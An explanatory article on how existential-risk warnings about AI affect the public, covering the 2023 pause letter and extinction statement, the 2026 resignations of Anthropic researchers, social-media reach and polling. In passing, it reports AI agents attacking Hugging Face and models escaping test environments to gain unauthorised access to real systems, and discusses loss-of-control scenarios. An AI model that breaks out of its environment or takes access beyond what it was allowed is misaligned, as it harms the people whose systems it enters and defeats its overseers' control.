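# Existential-risk language in AI safety advocacy and its effect on public engagement

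## What is existential-risk language, and how did it enter the public debate about AI?

Existential-risk language is public wording that presents artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to humanity's survival or to its control of its own future. AI safety campaigners use it, as do a number of prominent computer scientists and some heads of AI companies. Many of them hope that an alarmed public will press governments to act. Critics reply that such warnings frighten people without prompting them to act, or that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as job loss, bias or damage to children. This dispute is about how the warnings affect the public, which is a separate question from whether they are well founded.

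The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The second half of the definition includes futures that people survive, such as permanent subjection to machines. It excludes horrors from which humanity could recover, such as Bostrom's example of a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that extinction is a catastrophe only if it happens early, since physics guarantees that humanity will die out eventually.

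People use existential-risk language more loosely in public debate. People in the industry often share estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), so two people who quote the same figure may mean different events.

### From the pause letter to the warnings of 2026

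Warnings of this kind long predate OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, the same year Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In this debate, superintelligence means AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task.

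The campaigning phase began in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. Outside experts were to audit new safety rules in the meantime. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. It raised existential risk in a series of questions, including whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Other questions in the series were about propaganda and job losses, so the campaign's best-known early document mixed extinction with nearer harms.

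That spring Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay otherwise hostile to such warnings, reports that he wanted to be freer to "talk about the dangers of AI". By the end of 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would end the human race within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Arab News' *Democracy is in retreat and its adversaries on the rise*.

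On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. In the preamble, the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in remarks reproduced by TechYes that a long list of proposed interventions "dilutes the message". The phrase "risk of extinction from AI" spread quickly, and in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen,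 president of the European Commission, repeated it in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in a critical review of the academic literature.

Two years later, the demands had become stronger. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence built with anything like present techniques. In October of that year, the Future of Life Institute released a second statement, whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence rather than a six-month pause. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and "strong public buy-in" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The statement has drawn about 134,000 signatures.

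Warnings about AI were frequent in 2026. In February, Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had said the companies were gambling with human extinction. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and his colleague Evan Hubinger gave a numerical estimate of the danger. Bengio (2026) wrote in *AI Is at a Turning Point* that recent security incidents had given "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI".

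### Five kinds of statement

These statements make different claims, and a listener could accept one and reject another. Commentators still tend to group them all as "AI doom" and to call the speakers "doomers", a mostly pejorative label.

Hubinger said there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. This probability estimate specifies the severity, likelihood and time span of the risk, but suggests nothing the listener can do about it. It also sounds more exact than it can be because, as Axios points out, no scientific method exists for determining such odds.

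Figures of this kind are hard to compare because they can cover different periods, events and conditions. If Hubinger's 10 per cent applied afresh in each decade, the risk over thirty years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, well above Hinton's range for the same period. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, told CBS News that the probability was "way above 50%", but he was talking about loss of control, which is a different event from the one Hubinger estimated. Tegmark's figure also covered "the next few decades" and assumed that an unfettered race to build superintelligence continues.

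The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it gives no likelihood or date. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still sign it, believing that even a small chance of losing everything deserves attention. Agreement with the statement is therefore weak evidence that a person expects a catastrophe, which matters when interpreting polls that have used it. The term "global priority" is addressed to governments and institutions, and ordinary readers learn only that somebody should be doing more.

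The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional. It presents total loss of life as close to certain if the condition is met, but does not estimate whether or when anyone will build it. The condition also implies a remedy, which is not to build it and not to let others do so. Audiences may miss the condition, however. Bareis and colleagues borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" to describe how talk of what would follow if something happened turns into talk of what is coming. Someone who drops the condition from this title is left with a prophecy that everyone dies, which gives no reason to act.

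Diffuse alarm is less specific than any of these. "The world is in peril", a phrase from an Anthropic researcher's resignation letter of February 2026, conveys that something is gravely wrong, but not how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is, when it might come or what would help. Such wording is almost impossible to refute or act on. It can still serve as an opening. The pause letter began with "profound risks to society and humanity" and went on to make a precise demand.

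The fifth kind is the deadline, and "point of no return" is its usual form.

### "Point of no return": ahead of us or behind us?

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now leads a forecasting group, defined the date to worry about as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before machines hold visible power. In one of his scenarios, AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, and the people who saw this coming wish they had built a political movement earlier. He acknowledged that the loss might be gradual and might already have begun. The date must also depend on who is acting, since a government that can close data centres has longer than a research group that can only publish.

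Most speakers place the decisive point in the future. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that as early as 2027, and likely by 2030, society will have to choose whether to let AI systems train themselves without human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Warns 'Destruction of Humanity' as OpenAI Researcher Resigns*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of an approaching "technological point of no return". That phrase is the reporter's; the article quotes Wang as saying that how humanity acts "over the next year" will have great consequence. The same article cites Hinton's view that Congress has "maybe a year" to act. DitchAI, a small campaign site, runs a countdown clock. All of these imply that the listener, or at least some government, still has time to act, but not much.

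Others say we have already passed the point of no return. A columnist in the student newspaper The Observer wrote in *The Singularity* (2026), "Well, this is it. The point of no return." In The Hill's *Entering the singularity*, an opinion writer described the singularity, the moment when humans lose control of their inventions, as "already underway" and control over AI development as "an illusion". The same writer called recent AI results "the last warning to humanity", which is odd, because a warning is only useful if people can still act on it.

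The best-known example comes from *The Gentle Singularity*, an optimistic essay that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published in June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, so The Yeshiva World understandably reported in the headline of *AI REVOLUTION* that humanity "Has Passed The Point Of No Return". But Altman meant that there was no going back to a world without rapidly advancing AI, and he went on to list what people should do next, beginning with getting AI systems to act reliably on what humanity wants. Kokotajlo uses "point of no return" to mean the end of any chance to avert disaster. A reader who sees only the phrase can't tell which meaning the speaker intends.

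The difference matters for public engagement. Saying that we are approaching the point gives people a reason to hurry, while saying that we have passed it, on the most natural reading, gives them a reason to stop trying. The second message is the clearest example of disempowering rhetoric, which is wording that conveys a grave threat while implying that the audience cannot affect it.

### Who speaks this way, and what they ask for

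Campaign groups make the most specific demands. The Future of Life Institute first called for a pause and later for a prohibition. ControlAI wants countries to coordinate to prevent anyone from creating superintelligent AI. The Center for AI Safety asked for less in 2023, when Hendrycks spoke of guardrails, new institutions and global cooperation on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war.

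Researchers vary more in what they ask for. Bengio signed the pause letter, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million to build AI that does not act on goals of its own, as The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports. Kokotajlo told his followers in September 2026 that the situation "is insane and must not be allowed to continue". Hubinger's number does not itself include a call for action.

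Company heads warn of the danger while they continue to build AI. Altman signed the 2023 statement, and two years later his plan was to solve the safety problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Bengio and Altman could both sign the one-sentence statement because it proposed no remedy for them to disagree about. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further and called for slower development, with support from Altman and Musk, according to *Зловещо предупреждение за изкуствения интелект стресна света*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. Wang asked the industry for "meaningfully different actions" but did not tell listeners how they could help. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang had not said whether Meta would slow down or whether government should make it do so, Common Dreams reports.

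### From attention to action

Whether this language works depends on which kind of public engagement is being measured. Engagement runs roughly in stages, starting with attention, when people notice the warning. Next come concern, support for a policy, and salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they consider important. The last stage is action, such as contacting a representative or joining a march. Not everyone follows this order, and some people will march without ever ranking AI first.

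Attention, concern, support for regulation, salience and action have different requirements, so success at one stage does not carry over to the next. A startling sentence from a famous scientist is enough to get attention, but people must believe it to become concerned. Telling a pollster that one favours regulation takes little effort, but to be salient, AI must compete with other issues. A person can sincerely support strict rules for AI and still vote on rents and hospitals. Few people will take the time to act if they think it will make no difference.

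Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that existential warnings have stalled low on this ladder. They credit the 2023 statement with more public and media attention than any similar effort. Yet web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the statement, the pause letter and the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They also cite polls in which about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but AI ranks below war, climate change and unemployment.

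The pattern fits their argument, but search counts are a crude measure. People can want regulation without searching for the word, and nobody can observe whether they would have cared even less without the warnings. The authors also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and were looking for a better message. However, the gap between concern and salience does not depend on the search data, and supporters of existential warnings have to explain it too.

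### Terms for studying the effect of a warning

Framing means presenting a subject so that some considerations stand out more than others. News stories can present the same AI system as a rival to the human species, a threat to office jobs or a product that a company sold too early, and each framing suggests a different remedy. A fear appeal tries to persuade an audience by describing a threat to them. Most existential-risk language is a fear appeal, though a sober estimate given to a committee may not be meant as one.

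Efficacy is the belief that something can be done. It includes believing that a remedy would work (response efficacy) and that one can carry it out, either alone (self-efficacy) or with others (collective efficacy). Someone might believe that an international ban would prevent disaster but that she can't help bring one about, alone or with others. She would have response efficacy but neither self-efficacy nor collective efficacy. Fatalism is the stronger belief that the outcome is settled whatever anyone does.

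Researchers often use survey experiments to measure the effects of a message. They might give a thousand people an article about extinction, another thousand an article about job losses and a third thousand nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, and differences in the answers, beyond what chance would produce, can be attributed to the articles. An ordinary poll cannot do this, since people who have read a lot about extinction may have been worried to begin with. However, researchers usually record the answers within minutes, from people they asked to read the articles, so they learn more about immediate concern and policy support than about what people still think or do a month later.

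## How were the warnings of resigning researchers received in 2026?

Two researchers announced on the social network X in 2026 that they were leaving Anthropic, and their public warnings were received very differently. Mrinank Sharma resigned on 9 February, writing that "the world is in peril", and much of the coverage treated his letter as a curiosity. When Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, he wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 100 million views within days.

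### Sharma's letter

Sharma was well placed to make a detailed complaint. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he had worked at Anthropic since 2023, led its Safeguards Research Team, and developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. But he gave hardly any detail. He wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from "a whole series of interconnected crises", and that humanity's wisdom had to grow as fast as its power to affect the world, "lest we face the consequences". He did not list the crises or describe the consequences.

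The closest he came to an allegation was saying that Anthropic's staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes him at greater length and shows that he applied the same criticism to himself and to society at large. He named no decision, product or manager. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was also proud of his work at the company.

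Sharma did not ask his readers to do anything. He planned to take a poetry degree and devote himself to "courageous speech", and he added on X that he would move back to Britain and "become invisible for a period of time". A reader who took the warning seriously would have learned only that a man who knew a great deal about the danger was leaving to do something else. This comes close to disempowering rhetoric, though he never wrote that the danger was beyond remedy, and his statement that wisdom must grow presumably implies that it can.

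Landymore and Global News called the warning cryptic, and Landymore found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". PC Gamer made fun of the poem at the end and the four footnotes, one of which cited a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism", and quoted an X user who thought the AI safety resignation letter had become a literary genre. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and wrote in the *New York Times* that she did so because the company was putting advertisements into ChatGPT, where people confide their medical fears and relationship problems. Her complaint named a specific practice that readers could check and object to.

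### Coxon's thread

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model acquires its basic abilities, first at OpenAI and then for just four months at Anthropic. He resigned in seven short posts. The first accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In another he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who spoke sensibly to the press were frightened in private.

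Much of the coverage left out the later posts, which were about remedies. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which gives most of the thread in Croatian, includes Coxon's optimistic argument that recent security incidents had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. He doubted that the world was on course to prevent a global race, and thought that doing so might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by urging other laboratory researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of keeping their heads down.

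Coxon was therefore specific about the actors, the harm and the date, but he offered no evidence of wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and that he was worried about what racing would lead to (*Scoop*, 2026). In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he had produced no documents, proposed no legislation and left the public with no idea what to do. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". The complaint about legislation is a little unfair, since a temporary ban would presumably require legislation. But Forlini was right that he addressed his one direct request to a few thousand specialists. A friend who covers the arts asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and the thread contained no answer.

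Forlini's headline also shortened Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe into a claim about what AI could do. Coxon believes both claims, but they need different evidence, and his colleagues could simply confirm only the one about developers' beliefs.

Journalists disagreed about how to present Jacob Coxon. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) put "Crunch Time for Humanity" in the headline, using a phrase from inside the industry. Coxon had told the *Wall Street Journal* that "crunch time" and "endgame" were common expressions in the laboratories, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. The Los Angeles Times column *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) called him a whistleblower and took its title from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had wished a happy Coxon Day "to all who will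 one day celebrate it". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* was less respectful. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, thought that Coxon exaggerated how soon the danger would arrive but found his account of the laboratories plausible, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that concern generally rises with seniority.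 Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

People outside Anthropic's research staff also agreed with Jacob Coxon. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Amodei shared Coxon's diagnosis but differed on the response. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wanted a slower pace without halting training.

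These replies are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' fears accurately, but much weaker evidence about the danger itself. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and many serious researchers give far lower ones, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes. A listener could easily miss this distinction. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god". Ball cites the exchange as a sign of how little journalists question insiders.

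### What the view counts leave out

The *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the reach of three resignations. Sharma's announcement drew roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Coxon passed 100 million views within days. By about 12 September, his first post had 167 million views, 783,000 likes and 162,000 reposts, according to counters reproduced in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026).

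A view means only that the post appeared on a screen. One person can account for several views, and someone who scrolls past counts as much as someone who reads all seven posts and contacts a senator. Lichtenberg's article reports views but later mistakenly refers to "over 100 million accounts". Fewer than one view in 200 led to a like. Reposting takes slightly more commitment. Sharma had about five reposts per thousand views and Coxon about one, so Coxon's lead was about 32-fold in reposts, compared with 167-fold in views. The higher rate does not show that Sharma was the more persuasive writer, because a post that spreads widely reaches many people with little interest in its subject.

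The best measure of action is volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, a confederation of groups that campaigns for a halt to developing the most advanced AI. Sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reposted newspaper report. That is almost seven times the already raised level, and about four sign-ups for every million views of the post. The figures are PauseAI's own, and they don't show how many of the 681 signed up because of Coxon or how many attended anything afterwards.

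PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. The same report describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who was alarmed by the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. She joined Pull the Plug, a British group that favours direct action, and went on to help disrupt an industry dinner. She said it was easy to "fall into a spiral that it's too late", and she wanted to show people that they were not powerless. For her, at least, a frightening message led to action, but she had also found a group that gave her something to do.

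No comparable sign-up figures exist for the week of Sharma's letter. About three weeks later, some 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London, the largest AI protest Britain had seen, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. It is unclear how much Sharma's letter contributed to the increase, because the marchers' concerns included jobs, art and democracy, and two organisations had worked to bring them together. The march shows that the movement was growing before Coxon resigned.

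Messages to legislators would be an even better measure, since they take effort and have a political purpose. Forlini mentions people on social media who urged others to call their representatives after reading Coxon's post, but doesn't say how many calls were made. The Center for AI Safety is to deliver Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition for a global slowdown, to lawmakers. The petition form asks for a postcode so that each American signature can go to the right representative, which gives signing some political purpose, though it remains a small act. On 25 November, Gates (2026) still judged in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that "not enough people" were acting to slow AI down. Gates once worked full-time in grassroots advocacy and was appealing for money, so this view is informed but not disinterested.

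Polls do little to isolate Coxon's effect. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Five days after Coxon's post, the research firm Public First began a survey of 2,064 Americans for Politico, in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of the same outcome, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The second question is easier to agree with, because someone can think a catastrophe unlikely and still call the risk moderate, so the two results don't establish a ten-point rise.

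YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a like-for-like comparison over a longer period. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. The liberal increase cannot be attributed to one week, because three years of news separate the two readings. The conservative figure is some evidence against the view that Coxon raised concern across the whole country.

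### Why did Coxon's warning spread further?

The two resignations differed in wording, endorsers, publicity, preceding events and the public mood. Because there are only two cases and at least five differences, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered or whether several were needed together. Other warnings narrow the possibilities somewhat, because a supposed cause that was present in one of them without the same result cannot be enough by itself.

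Wording is the obvious possible explanation for the warnings' different view counts. Coxon named two companies and a lethal outcome in sentences that need no context, whereas Sharma's readers had to work out what he was worried about. Leike wrote plainly, but about neglected safety work rather than death, and his view count also falls between theirs. Yet Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier warnings since 2023 from people inside the leading laboratories, several of them far more senior than Coxon. Ball also stresses that Coxon and Hubinger claimed nothing new. Blunt language was evidently not enough to attract this much attention, though it may have been necessary.

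paddo attributes the reach to the replies, arguing that a resignation is one person's claim until serving colleagues confirm it. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, likewise found Hubinger's response more shocking than the resignation. The timing fits, because Hubinger replied early, before most of the views had accumulated. But in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. That was insider endorsement on a much larger scale, and it caused much less stir. Perhaps endorsement matters most when the thing endorsed is startling. Wording and endorsement are hard to separate in any case, since Sharma had written little that a colleague could confirm or deny.

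Publicity has received less attention as an explanation. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo, who regards this as an ordinary press embargo. Coxon then gave interviews to several national outlets following up the September story. Journalists who wanted to follow up the February story had no willing guest because Sharma had announced that he would become invisible.

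The summer's security incidents gave Coxon's readers something concrete to connect with his warning. PBS recalled in its coverage that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Forlini thinks the Hugging Face attack in particular showed the public how AI could "go rogue". PauseAI's sign-ups are better evidence for this explanation than any view count, because they had doubled after the attack but before Coxon's warning. The incidents alone prompted some people to sign up, and the much larger jump in September suggests that Coxon's warning, or the coverage of it, prompted others.

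Lichtenberg gives more weight to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Three polling and tracking organisations found that American opinion on them shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. On Lichtenberg's account, Coxon addressed people who already resented the industry, while Hinton had to rely on persuasion alone in 2023.

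This explanation works better for Hinton than for Sharma, whose letter appeared in the month opinion began to turn. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Opposition to a data centre does not imply any view about extinction, since a person may object to the electricity bill and think the extinction warnings are science fiction. The explanation would need a survey showing that opponents of data centres were more likely than similar people to believe or share Coxon's warning, and Lichtenberg reports none.

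His other suggestion is an availability cascade, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described. It starts when people repeat a vivid claim. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so the repetition makes the claim seem more plausible. More people then repeat it, and the cycle can continue without new evidence. Coxon's post drew responses from people well placed to spread its claim, including the investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

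Lichtenberg also mentions a related idea, the information cascade, in which people copy others for sensible reasons. Suppose that a danger has an even chance of being real, and that each person has a private hint that is right two times in three. The first two people follow their hints and announce that the danger is real, which makes the odds four to one in favor. A third person whose own hint points the other way should still put the odds at two to one in favor, and so makes the same announcement. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their announcements add no information. If there is in fact no danger, the first two people will both be wrong one time in nine, and everyone else will follow them.

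Lichtenberg emphasises that a cascade can spread a true claim as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claim. The cascade explanation is weak because it fits almost any outcome. Cascades can begin with accidents such as the timing of an algorithm or the first few accounts to share a post, and if Sharma's letter had taken off instead, the same theory would have explained that too. It also does not explain Hubinger and his colleagues well, because they had worked on the problem for years and were not copying a stranger. More than half of Americans had already told YouGov in 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity, so Coxon may have changed fewer minds than his view count suggests and mainly prompted people who were already worried to talk about it in the same week.

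## How many people think AI could end humanity, and how much does it matter to them?

Most Americans say that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but hardly any name it as one of the country's main problems. In polls from autumn 2026, the share of respondents who believed in this danger ranged from 17 to 73 per cent, depending on the question. When Gallup asked in September what the country's most important problem was, about 1 per cent mentioned technology of any kind.

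### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a poll that asked registered voters whether AI could get out of control. Public First's poll for Politico let people choose between levels of risk, and The Blaze breaks down the answers. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked how great the risk was of each possible consequence on a list, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a syndicated copy of ABC's report. For comparison, this section also includes YouGov's October 2025 survey for Yahoo News.

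| Poll | Date and sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Reuters | Six days to 5 October 2026; 3,526 registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
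| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025; 1,770 US adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 US adults, with some questions put to half of them | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | As above | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Public First, polling for Politico, and Ipsos questioned national samples a month apart, and Public First's figure was almost twice as high. Most of the difference comes from which levels of risk each figure includes. Politico's 63 per cent consists of 17 per cent who thought destruction almost certain, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. Without the moderate group the total is 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent who told Ipsos that the risk was high. A campaigner can therefore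 cite a respectable poll to say that nearly two-thirds of Americans see the danger, and a sceptic can cite another to say that only a third take it seriously. Headlines can make these differences harder to see. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted all three groups as people who fear that outcome, though the largest group had called the risk only moderate.

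Only a repeated question can show whether belief is growing. Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI getting out of control in August 2025 and again in October 2026, and roughly the same share of people agreed both times. The Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation post and weeks of television coverage all came between the two polls. People who already agreed may have become more worried, which this kind of question would not measure. But the polls show no sign that the warnings of 2026 persuaded many people who had previously dismissed the danger.

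Extinction also ranks low when people compare it with other risks. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it will eliminate many jobs, and 62 per cent that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, reports the same order. Most people worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but more worried about people using the models to harm others. This is awkward for campaigners, whose best-known warnings are about machines escaping human control, the danger that fewer people put first.

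The partisan gap also depends on the question. ABC found that 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, which grouped people by their 2024 vote, 17 per cent on each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But 26 per cent on the left and 17 per cent on the right chose "significant" risk.

Public First also asked its questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. More than half of respondents in every country saw at least a moderate risk, and close to two-thirds did in Britain, France, Canada and the United States, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Across the six countries, an average of 12 per cent answered "almost certainly", the Ukrainian site Irtafax reports, so Americans were more likely than average to give this answer. Between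 22 and 33 per cent in each country saw a very low risk or none.

### Why agreement can overstate conviction

Agreeing with a pollster has no consequences for the respondent, and people tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, particularly on subjects they have thought little about.

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and found that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. It also found that year that 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. If the samples were alike, a large share of those who agreed with the statement must have been unworried, even if everyone who disagreed was unworried too.

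The most common reason for rejecting the statement was that other problems mattered more. A person can object to the word "priority" for this reason while accepting that AI might kill everyone. The 26 per cent who rejected the statement therefore included people who did not dispute the danger, and the 59 per cent who agreed with it probably included people who thought the danger was remote.

A weather forecaster who says "70 per cent" on many days can check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of them. Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once, and most people have never had a reason to make one. Poll respondents have to answer within seconds, and their answers can depend on the options, the previous question or that week's news. Some would probably choose a different answer if the pollster called again a month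 later. The steady 62 per cent in the Reuters polls does not rule this out, because the total stays the same if equal numbers of people switch each way.

Words such as "moderate" and "likely" also mean different things to different people. Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade. If YouGov had asked him whether AI was likely to destroy humanity, he could honestly have said no, since an event with a 10 per cent chance usually does not happen. Politico's pollsters would presumably have recorded him as seeing a significant risk. YouGov's 53 per cent might therefore exclude one of the year's most widely reported alarmists and include people who had given AI no thought before the interview.

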